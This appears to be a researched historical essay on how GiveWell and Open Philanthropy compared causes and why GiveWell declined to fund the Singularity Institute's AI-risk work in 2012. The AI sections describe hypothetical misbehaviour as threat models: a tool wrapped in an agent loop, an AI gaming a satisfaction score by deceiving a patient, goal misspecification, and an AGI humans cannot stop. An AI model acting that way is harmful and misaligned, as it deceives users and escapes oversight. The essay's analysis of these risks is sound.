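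Another commenter, David Barry, tried to show how much the spread of the prior matters. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, and assumed that it described the best 5% of them. If the middle 95% of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, the typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ only by a factor of ten, the figure is about $260. Barry later realised that he had not adjusted the $100 estimate itself, so neither figure is usable, but the gap between them still shows how sensitive the answer is to the spread.

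Karnofsky accepted that choosing the prior was a problem. When BeerAdvocate weakened its own prior, lesser-known beers displaced the mainstream ones at the top of its list, and he could find no formal justification for either the old setting or the new one. For charities, he couldn't even say which group's average to use. His formula therefore supports the general rule that donors should discount less reliable estimates more heavily, but it doesn't give the size of the discount in any real case. He said he had more confidence in his intuitions than in the formal argument. He thought his intuition drew on far more information than he could write down, and that a formula would discard most of it, but he admitted that "going with one's gut" can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe.

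A commenter posting as Jonah S. argued that causes may differ in value by many orders of magnitude, and that intuition often misses differences that large. He expected detailed modelling to be especially useful for comparing catastrophic risks with each other and with aid. Amodei disagreed. He thought most of the extreme technological threats people had proposed were poorly understood and fairly distant, so what mattered was whether anyone could do anything about them yet. If so, acting would be a good bet without a detailed calculation, and otherwise there was nothing to calculate. The risks to humanity he took seriously in 2011 were mainly asteroids and nuclear war.

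Informal judgement is also open to the error that Karnofsky was trying to correct. When somebody picks the best-looking of many uncertain options, they have probably overestimated it, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as one proposed solution, and points out that a donor who compares their feelings about several groups is still uncertain, possibly biased, and choosing the best of many. Leaving out the numbers doesn't remove the problem, and makes the mistake harder for others to find.

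### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In June 2014, Karnofsky gave a broader defence of judgement in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*. In **sequence thinking**, a person uses one model of the world, breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever conclusion the guesses imply together. In **cluster thinking**, a person considers the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight of each according to its uncertainty.

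Karnofsky illustrated the difference between sequence and cluster thinking with two imaginary charities, one that vaccinates children and one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccination twice. They cut the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves 1/8,000 of it. Space research still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, and guesses about the value of colonising space can easily be that large. A cluster thinker counts the same calculation as weak evidence for space research, and gives more weight to the vaccination charity's better-founded estimate, its stronger organisation and the better record of charities like it.

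Karnofsky said that cluster thinking "sandboxes" uncertain arguments. An uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than if the figure were 10. An argument can be uncertain without its conclusion being improbable. Someone might put the chance that a charity fails for some unforeseen reason at 50%, the same as the chance that a coin lands heads, but more information is much more likely to change the charity estimate. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a technical supplement, rejects adjusting both probabilities for uncertainty and then using them in the same way, because people should be more hesitant to act when they are less sure of their reasoning.

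Karnofsky worried mainly that one bad number can ruin the result of sequence thinking. The economist Robin Hanson had listed ten conditions that must all hold for it to be worth paying to have one's body frozen after death, and had given each a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplying ten such probabilities gives between about 0.1% and 11%. But if one of them should really have been one in 100,000, or if Hanson had missed a condition that unlikely, the product would be tens of thousands of times too high. Karnofsky also pointed out that good forecasters usually combine several models and are suspicious of any that differs wildly from the rest.

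Screening causes on three criteria fits the way GiveWell tended to compare its options, which was to rate them on several criteria, using something close to a scale from poor to excellent, and to prefer those that did well on more than one. On such a scale a cause can get no more than the top mark for importance. If the criteria were multiplied, a guess about trillions of future lives would outweigh whatever the staff had learned about the other two. Shallow investigations were also too brief to support finer grades.

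Karnofsky had already applied this reasoning to causes in *Flow Through Effects Conversation* (2013), a recorded phone call with Carl Shulman, Nick Beckstead, Robert Wiblin of Giving What We Can, and Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley. The others wanted GiveWell to study the long-run effects of its causes. Karnofsky agreed that these mattered a great deal, but said he was very unlikely to drop a promising, uncrowded cause because of a rough calculation about what would happen thousands of years from now. He cared less about whether a calculation favoured one cause by a factor of 10 or 1,000 than about whether he could be confident that the cause was at least 1.5 times as good. Crowdedness was in some ways his favourite question, because it mattered and the staff could answer it. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it can give the most answerable criterion too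 much influence.

In the comments on the 2014 post, Wiblin objected to the cap on importance. In his example, a cluster thinker gives a space charity full marks because the solar system is vast, but still prefers another charity. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The decision stays the same because the space charity already has full marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking makes mistakes less often, but that its mistakes fall in the cases where most is at stake, so it could do worse on average. Karnofsky answered that ignoring the discovery might be quite rational, and he denied that his method gave up average results for the sake of typical ones. He expected people to correct much of the remaining insensitivity to scale by exploring and strengthening neglected arguments.

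Beckstead feared that a well-run, transparent opera charity might beat an average vaccination charity by scoring well on less important criteria. Karnofsky replied that an argument's certainty limits how much weight it can have but doesn't determine that weight. He said a moderately certain argument can count for a lot if it concerns something very important, and a highly certain one can settle the matter. Beckstead and another commenter, Helen Toner, also worried about rationalisation, because someone with ten reasons for a view can lose one without changing their mind. Karnofsky conceded this and agreed that critics can more easily check a chain of explicit steps.

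The technical supplement illustrated Wiblin's concern. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a commenter, noticed that its worked example presented medians as averages. Karnofsky added a disclaimer and gave both figures. For one of the models the median was 22,545 and the average was about 156 billion, because a few extreme possibilities accounted for almost all of the expected value. He said that the averages followed the same pattern as the medians, but they were so high that even the pessimistic models implied an enormous expected value.

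Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking. He recommended it for generating and testing ideas, and cluster thinking for making the final choice. He also said he had at first dismissed some people's views on the most worrying catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later found that they had more research behind them than he had thought. Under his own method, that discovery was a reason to give their arguments more weight, even if the conclusions had not changed.

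### Hits-based giving

In *Hits-based giving*, Karnofsky (2016) compared philanthropy to a business in which a few enormous successes make up for many failures. He wrote that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. He gave the example of two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and he considered them equally promising.

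Karnofsky supported the comparison with historical examples. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid for research on crops in poor countries that helped to start the Green Revolution, which Wikipedia credited with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone had funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, according to a history of its development. Conservative donors had spent heavily on changing the American legal profession without being able to predict whether they would succeed. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. He recognised that looking at successes hides the failures, but he thought there had been fairly few comparable philanthropists.

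The essay rejected several rules that GiveWell's readers might have expected, such as requiring strong evidence, a high probability of success, or agreement with experts. Good evidence usually takes a long and well-funded effort to produce, so a funder who insisted on it would mostly back ideas that others had already explored. Karnofsky also wanted as few people as possible to make each decision, because a compromise between many people is likely to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. He kept the three criteria because he thought each made a hit more likely.

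Much of this is compatible with the 2011 post, which criticised taking estimates literally, not the aim of maximising expected value. The post's adjustment is for doubt about the figures in an estimate. A 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths would need no adjustment if both figures were known, even though the bet would be risky. In 2014 Karnofsky also argued for betting on unusual ideas that were probably flawed, as long as the bets helped people test and improve the ideas and did not get in the way of better bets.

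His attitude to evidence is harder to reconcile. In 2011 he generally preferred strong evidence that a gift would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more, and he described his prior about charity as sceptical. The formula is consistent with his later view if his prior had widened, as in the last rows of the table, and a history with a few very large successes is a reason to widen it. But he did not make that calculation, and a few famous cases cannot show how wide the prior should be.

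His advice on judging importance fits least well. Ideally, he wrote, a funder would assign a probability to every outcome. In practice Open Philanthropy had largely used the best plausible case, meaning the good that a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals. The best plausible case leaves out both the chance of success and the reliability of the estimate, which donors should never ignore, according to the 2011 post. Karnofsky's safeguards were to look at the worst plausible case as well, search for counterarguments, and rely on staff who knew a field deeply. These precautions are reasonable but depend on the judgement of a few people who may all make the same mistake. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might end up in an "echo chamber" and thought that avoiding the risk altogether would mean missing too many good opportunities. The essay appeared a month before Open Philanthropy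 made AI risk a major priority, a decision in which Karnofsky also appealed to expected value.

In a talk that Open Philanthropy (2017) published, Karnofsky described ten big bets of which nine fail, "even comically", and one does well enough to justify them all. It was an open question whether philanthropy has such odds, and *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a proposal from December 2016, suggested a study to find out. The proposal interpreted him as saying that 90% of the grants would have no impact, but he had said only that Open Philanthropy was willing to make grants with those odds.

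### How the funder describes the criteria now

Emily Oehlsen, then a managing director of Open Philanthropy, explained its method to economists in a 2024 paper, *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*. She described the three criteria as proxies for expected cost-effectiveness. Staff use them where a direct estimate would be too difficult or too prone to error. On this view, neglect matters only as a sign that a dollar may go further.

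Oehlsen's paper is about the part of the portfolio that covers human health and incomes, where the funder does calculate a score. One unit is the value of an extra dollar to somebody who earns $50,000 a year, and a year of healthy life counts as 100,000 units. In 2021 the funder set its minimum at about 1,000 units for each dollar spent, or a year of healthy life for $100 or less. To find new causes, staff also compare spending with the size of the problem. Oehlsen estimated that philanthropists spent about 45 cents on lead poisoning for each year of healthy life lost to it, roughly a hundredth of the figure for malaria or tuberculosis. She noted that this ratio does not measure tractability, which she called the hardest criterion to assess because so many causes fall in a vague middle range.

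The funder does not use a single score to compare all causes. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, after the funder was renamed Coefficient Giving, Berger explained that a common unit for human lives, animal suffering and the survival of humanity would produce all-or-nothing results. If a year of animal suffering counts for anything like a year of human life, nearly all the money should go to animals, and if it counts for nothing, none should. The funder therefore uses shared units within each area where it can, and divides its budget between areas according to how much weight it gives the values behind them.

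The weights of the criteria have also changed. Coefficient Giving's current page on the subject, *Strategic Cause Selection*, says the funder now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago and somewhat less on tractability. The funder has found that very large problems can offer better opportunities than smaller ones where progress looks easier, and that a cause that seems hopeless in its second year may look quite different by its fifth. Its example is the campaign to legalise more house-building in American cities, which it supported early and which has since won major reforms in New York and California. *Strategic Cause Selection* also says that a cause need not be neglected if it is important enough. Berger's article, by contrast, reports more emphasis on both importance and neglectedness.

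Berger gave a related reason in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The funder had traditionally tried to make its last dollar do equal good in every area, but many of its best grants became possible only after its staff recruited a founder or helped set up an organisation. A calculation based on the projects already available would have missed those grants.

The new weights are based on examples of the funder's own successes. These examples show that early judgements of tractability can be badly wrong, but a fair test would also count the causes that looked hopeless at the start and stayed that way.

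## Why did GiveWell decline to fund AI risk work in 2012?

GiveWell took a position on AI risk before it had any criteria for comparing causes. Readers had asked several times about the Singularity Institute, which wanted to make the arrival of smarter-than-human AI safe, and Karnofsky responded in June 2010 with a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He believed that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think that giving to the Institute was a strong opportunity to do good. He admitted that he knew the issue only from two blogs and from talking to the Institute's president, Michael Vassar.

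In the comments, Karnofsky added that he would have paid a lot for a project that cut the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1%, but no proposal he had heard had convinced him that it would make a noticeable difference. It bothered him that the arguments for these proposals would have sounded just as good whatever the facts about the world, the plan or the people were.

Nick Beckstead compared the problem to voting. A voter in a swing state may have a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and voting can still be reasonable. An effort with the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save about seven lives on average, counting only people alive in 2010. Karnofsky replied that he was troubled by having no real sense of how likely these projects were to succeed, not by small probabilities. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance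 of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures. Beckstead answered that people who cannot name an exact probability can often name a minimum. Karnofsky said that he could not comfortably name even a minimum for the Institute's chance of success.

### The exchange with Jaan Tallinn

In May and June 2011, Karnofsky debated the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who co-founded Skype and supported the Institute. They published notes from a phone call, which Dario Amodei joined, and the emails that followed (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

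Tallinn put the chance that humanity would die in an AI disaster at more than 10%, and compared himself to a patient with a terminal disease, who looks for a cure even if the time is not ideal. Karnofsky thought the Institute's research was "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". He expected people with specialised AI programs to become far better at this kind of research long before anybody built a general AI. One such program, good only at philosophy, might quickly make all the Institute's work obsolete.

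Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed little about dates. Tallinn thought there was at least a 10% chance that somebody would, within two decades, build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. Karnofsky said that this did not sound unreasonable. By "far in the future" he meant that many other inventions would come first, even if they all came within 20 years.

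Karnofsky also doubted that an AGI would act on its own. He imagined one that worked like Google Maps, where a user would state a goal and the program would predict the results of many possible actions, score them and display the best one. Tallinn warned that such a program would need enormous powers of prediction, and that nobody had shown it could make those predictions without side effects. He also warned that somebody could easily connect it to a simple "master" program that kept asking for the best next step and carried it out. His example was a master program that asked which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

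Karnofsky agreed that his imagined system would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands, since it would help its users get whatever they wanted. But he thought the Institute's research on safe goals would not reduce this danger, because greedy or malicious users would have no interest in it.

By the end, each man thought the other's view depended on too many assumptions. As Tallinn understood it, Karnofsky was assuming that the first AGI would be a tool like Google Maps, have no side effects, and never help anybody build a more dangerous kind. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10%, and probably below 1%. Karnofsky said this description of his view was close enough, although he thought it most likely that specialised AI would overtake the Institute's work before AGI existed. Tallinn also thought a modest chance of being useful justified the research, given the stakes, while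 Karnofsky wanted a positive reason to think it would help.

### The danger of a friendly goal

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, a community blog where the Institute had many supporters. In the essay he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Institute. GiveWell endorsed the decision, but the arguments were his own. Tuna, Amodei and Beckstead were among those who commented on a draft.

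He began by summarising the Institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody may build an AGI far more intelligent than people. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. It will reshape the world to get the highest score it can, and humans will be unable to stop it. Most possible utility functions leave out nearly everything people value, so researchers must work out in advance how to write a "Friendly" one.

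Karnofsky objected that an AGI with a supposedly Friendly utility function would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument for its design, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%. The programmers might fail to express their values correctly, or the values might lead to catastrophe even if expressed correctly. The AGI might also have a mistaken picture of the world that did no visible harm until it had already changed a great deal. He quoted a Less Wrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way, and this plan allowed no test before the AGI was switched on.

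Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, replied in June. He agreed that the problem was very hard, but he didn't expect a proof to guarantee safety. He said the proof was meant to keep an AI's goals stable while it rewrote its own code, and that most of the work lay in choosing the right thing to prove. He also asked how Karnofsky could know that 100 excellent experts would fail, arguing that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. Karnofsky had already admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure, which he based on his general experience of untested plans.

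Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, added in July that the objection was not really a reason to reject the Institute's research. Research on Friendly AI can still reduce the risk even if Friendly AI is very hard. To show that the research was harmful, Karnofsky needed a safer approach that it was drawing people away from, and he thought tool AI was that approach.

### Tools and agents

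In Karnofsky's definition, tools and agents both use the data they have to calculate which action would do best on some measure. A tool's instructions then tell it to explain the calculation to its user, while an agent's tell it to carry out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool that scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can take, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. Karnofsky thought Google Maps had no reason to trick anybody, because it was not trying to bring anything about.

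He argued that nearly all existing software could work as a tool, including Watson, the IBM program that had won *Jeopardy!*. An AGI would therefore probably work as one too, unless somebody gave a good reason why it could not. Programmers could inspect its reasoning and use its advice to design a safe agent, which might make the Institute's theory unnecessary. He had found almost nothing from the Institute that addressed this possibility. He thought that by concentrating on agents, the Institute was encouraging a more dangerous kind of AI than ordinary software development would produce.

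Karnofsky had heard the argument that people might build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore the Institute's theory, because using it would only slow them down. He thought security measures would be a better defence.

Yudkowsky argued that a tool was much harder to make safe than the word suggested. Google Maps can find a good route with a standard search method because roads are simple. A general planner would face far too many possible actions to check, so it would need its own ways of finding promising ones. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to show that every position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, and they had to invent new methods to do it. A planner that outdid people on problems like this would have to do original research and write its own programs.

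Explaining a plan to the user was another difficulty. A system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and perhaps no human could check that the protein would work. If its designers scored it on how well the user understood the plan, or on how pleased the user was, it might find a bad way to raise the score. One commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will despair and die sooner, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky's point was that turning the English phrase "only make suggestions" into a precise program raises many of the problems the Institute was studying, though he did not claim that this particular failure was likely.

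He also challenged the claim that most software is a tool. Computers manage their memory without the user's approval, cars adjust their own fuel mixture, and trading programs buy and sell in fractions of a second. People tend to forget this kind of software because they notice only the software they interact with. He did not think the Institute had been negligent in failing to discuss tool AI, since it had not been the obvious answer to pioneers of the field such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky either.

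This reply did not show that tools were as dangerous as agents. Yudkowsky conceded that tool AI might be the right approach, and in an earlier comment under Karnofsky's essay he had said he was not completely denying that it might be safer. He also accepted that a planner that never changed itself would remove one part of the problem. He mainly argued that somebody had to compare the designs, and that this was a job for the specialists the Institute wanted to hire. Muehlhauser agreed that the Institute had not previously addressed the tool argument clearly in writing.

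Karnofsky also conceded it was plausible that AGI would need a very different approach from ordinary software, but he still wanted to know what the differences were. He and Yudkowsky ended up arguing about whether people can understand complicated programs. Yudkowsky mentioned the winning entry in a competition to predict how Netflix customers would rate films, which blended 107 algorithms and whose predictions would be hard to explain. Karnofsky's intuition was that its makers had good ways of seeing why it recommended what it did, though neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

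The leading AI systems of 2026 work as agents that write and run code, operate other software and complete long tasks with little supervision. Karnofsky was therefore wrong to treat tools as the default, and Tallinn and Muehlhauser were right that people would have strong reasons to turn tools into agents. But the same models can also just answer questions. Developers turn them into agents largely by connecting them to other software and running them in a loop, much like Tallinn's master program. So the rise of agents does not prove that a very capable AI has to be an agent, which is what Karnofsky had asked the Institute to show. It also leaves open whether tools or agents are safer, and whether the Institute's theory was the right preparation, since developers now shape their systems by training them on text and feedback rather than writing out a utility function by hand.

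### Too many conditions

Karnofsky thought the Institute's scenario was far more specific than it first appeared. It required a sudden jump to AGI, whereas he expected steady progress in specialised programs, which might change the world so much that research from 2012 would no longer apply. Even if the jump came, he thought the AGI might be safe. Watson's makers judged its intelligence by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so in practice they could hardly make it more intelligent without making it more useful. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless.

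Muehlhauser replied that the case for working on AI risk did not need a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, they would not necessarily do what people wanted, research could improve the odds, and few people were doing it. He added that change could be rapid even if no AI improved itself. If the hardware for AGI arrived years before the software, people could copy the first successful program onto billions of machines at once. His argument is broader than the one Karnofsky had attacked and easier to accept. But it gives much less guidance on what to research in 2012, so it does not address Karnofsky's point about obsolete work.

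Karnofsky also thought AGI might be too distant to matter yet, might be less powerful than the Institute supposed, or might negotiate with humans instead of attacking them. But he wrote that if these had been his only objections, he would have found the scenario likely enough to be worth investing in.

### Doubts about the organisation

Most of GiveWell's earlier recommendations rested on evidence about a method, such as distributing bednets. The Singularity Institute was attempting something new, so Karnofsky had to judge its people, and he saw little sign that they suited the task. They had published an enormous amount without clearly answering his main objections, and few impressive outsiders had endorsed their specific views. The Institute's two best-known supporters were the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and their talks led him to suspect that both disagreed with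 it about safety.

He also worried that the Institute's staff and supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational, without the achievements he would expect as evidence. This could lead them to dismiss critics and hire people who already agreed with them. In 2011 he had suggested a test. If the Institute had special insight into AI, it should be able to produce something commercially useful along the way, such as better translation software. Tallinn had compared this to demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. The comparison is fair as a point about the goal, but a donor still needs a way to tell whether the researchers are any good.

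The Institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser conceded much of this. Before the essay appeared, he told Karnofsky that the complaints were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment on Less Wrong, he wrote that since September 2011 the Institute had gained a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports and several people watching its bank accounts, and that it expected to publish more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He said this showed an organisation "finally reaching a 'basic' level" of competence. He had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate when he started there as an intern in April 2011, but he no longer did.

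The reforms were also relevant to another of Karnofsky's claims, that withholding money from the Institute would probably help its mission more than giving it. Yudkowsky said the improvements could not have happened without more money than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that many of them had cost almost nothing and that several came straight out of a beginner's guide to running non-profits. Yudkowsky then explained that he had meant only that he had not been able to run the organisation himself, and that donations had kept it going until it found somebody who could.

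The formal replies did not persuade Karnofsky. He accepted that some of his criticisms had less force if the Institute had a broad mission, such as hosting experts on every aspect of AI risk. But a donor could not easily check progress towards such a mission, and would need more confidence in the people. Muehlhauser compared the Institute with the few charities that worked on AI, while Karnofsky compared it with every other charity that asked for money. Karnofsky also thought that Muehlhauser had shown how valuable it would be to handle AI well, but not how likely a donor was to help. GiveWell Labs later called this tractability, and Karnofsky's doubts about it mattered more to the decision than any doubt about the size of the problem.

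### "Even a chance"

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the Institute deserved money even if its arguments were weak, because a tiny chance of saving humanity was worth so much. He called this a form of Pascal's Mugging and referred readers to his 2011 argument for discounting unreliable estimates. He also pointed out that the Institute's leading figures rejected the supporters' argument. Muehlhauser confirmed this in his reply and said the Institute believed its chance of making a large difference was not tiny.

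Karnofsky's disagreement with the Institute therefore depended little on the dispute about tiny probabilities. He estimated a chance of up to 10% that the difference between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would matter, which is far from negligible when humanity's survival is at stake. He declined to fund the Institute because he thought its work was unlikely to help even if the difference did matter, and might make matters worse.

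### One organisation and a whole field

Karnofsky objected to the Institute and its argument, but not to the wider cause. In the same essay he called reducing global catastrophic risks, especially those that might cause human extinction, a promising cause that was on GiveWell Labs' agenda, and GiveWell Labs named such risks among its first priorities that month. He advised donors who cared about the cause to put money into a fund reserved for future grants. He wrote that an organisation does not deserve support just because it is the only one working on a problem. He kept to the distinction between the organisation and the cause in later talks. *Conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014) records a meeting that January at which Yudkowsky said he had seen little of Karnofsky's views on the subject. Karnofsky told him that he was interested in global catastrophic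 risks in general, not only in those that might end humanity.

But the distinction left GiveWell little AI work to support. Muehlhauser counted only two organisations that worked directly on the risk, the Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Some of Karnofsky's objections would also have applied to a better-run group, such as his argument that research done in 2012 was likely to be obsolete before anybody needed it. GiveWell had not yet studied AI as a cause and adopted its three standard questions only a year later, so the essay does not show how AI would have compared with pandemics or asteroids.

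Karnofsky promised to read up to 50,000 words of official response, and said that better arguments, achievements or endorsements could change his mind. He later changed his mind on several of these points, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy made a grant to the Institute, by then called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### The strategy meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is an edited transcript. Karnofsky said that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to each other about MIRI's strategy without really knowing what it was. Muehlhauser explained that other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy and community-building, so MIRI could now concentrate on technical research. This partly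 answered Karnofsky's 2012 complaint that MIRI's activities did not match its goals.

Steinhardt and Amodei questioned the technical approach. Steinhardt thought statistical methods could be very robust and methods based on logic were unlikely to work for human-level AI. Yudkowsky replied that good behaviour in 10,000 tests is weak evidence about an AI that has since become far more powerful, because it will face choices that no test included. He described an AI that learns to make people happy by making them smile, and later discovers it can produce smiles by covering the world with pictures of smiling faces.

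Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because an AI that confused smiles with happiness would understand the world too poorly to be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference, and that the programmers would have misunderstood what it was trying to do. An AI with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can correct itself, but it can't discover from observing the world that its goals are wrong. Better knowledge would therefore make an AI more capable without improving its goals. This was the strongest reply yet to Karnofsky's suggestion that safety might come with intelligence.

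The old argument about tools also became clearer. Karnofsky agreed that people would have to solve the hard philosophical problems at some point, but expected them to do it better with more advanced AI to experiment on. He compared this future "laboratory" with MIRI's "laboratory of pure theory". Yudkowsky thought an AI that answered questions and had no goals might be possible, but would take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. This surprised Amodei, who had understood Yudkowsky to think such a system unsafe or incoherent. Yudkowsky expected programmers to need goal-directed AI to help them build anything so capable, while Amodei and Steinhardt thought ordinary programming tools might be enough.

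They also disagreed about whether anybody else would do the work. Steinhardt thought companies would have good reasons to make AI systems infer people's goals correctly. When Yudkowsky asked who was working on it, Steinhardt did not know of anybody working on the full problem, though he described research in which a program infers an expert driver's goals by watching them drive. Yudkowsky expected the full problem to be just as neglected in 30 years.

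MIRI (2014) summarised the disagreements in a text that all five had approved. Karnofsky thought academics mainly lacked a habit of choosing their subjects by how much good the work could do, and that there would be plenty of good researchers if somebody could interest academics in AI safety. Steinhardt and Amodei believed a plain-English description of the problem would be enough to get academics started. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve between half and four-fifths of a problem before it could hand the rest to anybody else.

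## How did AI compare with other global catastrophic risks in 2014 and early 2015?

By June 2014 GiveWell Labs had published shallow investigations of seven risks: climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, geomagnetic storms and biosecurity. Geomagnetic storms are solar disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can damage power grids. The staff used "biosecurity" to mean protection against pandemics, biological weapons and dangerous biological research. They had also studied geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and had begun to investigate AI. Berger compared these causes that month in his post on possible focus areas.

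### Why the whole category seemed worth funding

Natural catastrophes are so rare that they probably kill only hundreds or thousands of people a year on average. Berger therefore argued that catastrophic risks were important because new technologies might be much more dangerous than nature, and because a catastrophe would affect later generations.

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everybody. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the deaths of the last 1% made far more difference, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Open Philanthropy's staff quoted this argument in their investigation of catastrophic risks in general. But they also recorded the opposing view, that it is not bad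 to prevent future people from existing, and left the question open.

The importance of man-made risks depended less on whether people not yet born were counted. Berger guessed at a 1% chance of extreme harm over 50 to 100 years. If that harm killed all of the roughly seven billion people then alive, the expected toll would be about a million deaths a year, without counting anybody born later.

On crowdedness, Berger expanded on Karnofsky's 2012 point that no interest group lobbies governments to prepare for catastrophes. Most of the benefit of preventing one goes to future generations, who cannot hold today's institutions to account, and the rest is spread thinly among living people. Insurance companies paid little attention to very improbable risks. Rob Reich, a member of GiveWell's board, had argued that philanthropy is unusually well suited to long time horizons, but philanthropists mostly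 ignored these risks too.

Tractability was the weak point, because humanity has little practice with such events and may have to get its response right the first time. A donor would also struggle to tell whether a grant had reduced the risk, as Karnofsky had pointed out in 2012.

Berger tentatively concluded that the category's importance and neglect outweighed its low tractability. This conclusion depends on treating neglect as a sign of unused opportunities. Chris Corliss, a reader, objected in the comments on GiveWell's blog that the absence of other donors does not make a new donor effective. Berger agreed that neglect only suggested overlooked opportunities and that there might be no good ones. He planned to look for them in each field before committing.

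### Natural and man-made risks

Berger reasoned that natural hazards probably do not pose a high risk of extinction, because modern humans have existed for several hundred thousand years. If the chance of extinction had been 10% in every 10,000 years, the chance of surviving 30 such periods, or 300,000 years, would have been 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Since humans did survive, the true risk was probably lower.

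This calculation sets only a rough upper limit. A 10% chance every 10,000 years is about 0.1% per century. If the risk were ten times lower, at 0.01% per century, humans would have had a 74% chance of surviving for 300,000 years, so their survival does not show whether the risk is that high or much lower. The calculation also covers only extinction, but GiveWell Labs was interested in lesser catastrophes too.

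Berger warned that "anthropic bias" can make this kind of reasoning suspect. Only a species that has survived can look back on its history, so people would see a long record of survival even if most species like theirs had died out early. He kept the argument because the evidence about particular hazards supported the same conclusion.

The staff had also made a rough estimate from the fossil record, which shows five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, or roughly one every 100 million years. That gives a one-in-a-million chance per century. They could easily believe the true figure was ten or a hundred times higher or lower.

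Nuclear weapons and biotechnology are only decades old, and the most dangerous technologies may not exist yet, so human history offers little guidance about them. Corliss asked why humanity's long survival was not equally good evidence against humanity destroying itself. Berger answered that technologies capable of global destruction are several orders of magnitude younger than humanity.

Berger's answer is sound, but it only removes a reason to feel reassured, and anyone who believes that a new technology is dangerous still needs evidence about that technology. The staff quoted a similar argument about natural and man-made risks by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom accepted that most of the danger might come from speculative scenarios whose probability nobody could estimate rigorously. Carl Shulman had also told the staff that people who believe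 the risks are large are more likely to write about them, which biases the published estimates.

The particular natural risks seemed unpromising. Astronomers had already found most of the dangerous asteroids. Volcanic eruptions large enough to cause major crop failures probably happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and nobody can prevent them or predict them well. People lived without antibiotics until about 1940, so Berger doubted that resistant microbes threatened civilisation. Estimates for geomagnetic storms conflicted. One consultant warned that the worst storm in 200 years could cause a "years-long global blackout", while a study estimated that a storm of that size might cut off power to about 10% of Americans for two weeks to two years.

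### Berger's ranking

Berger's impression was that American philanthropists already spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions. He named biosecurity, geoengineering and AI as the leading contenders, in the order he would have chosen them that day.

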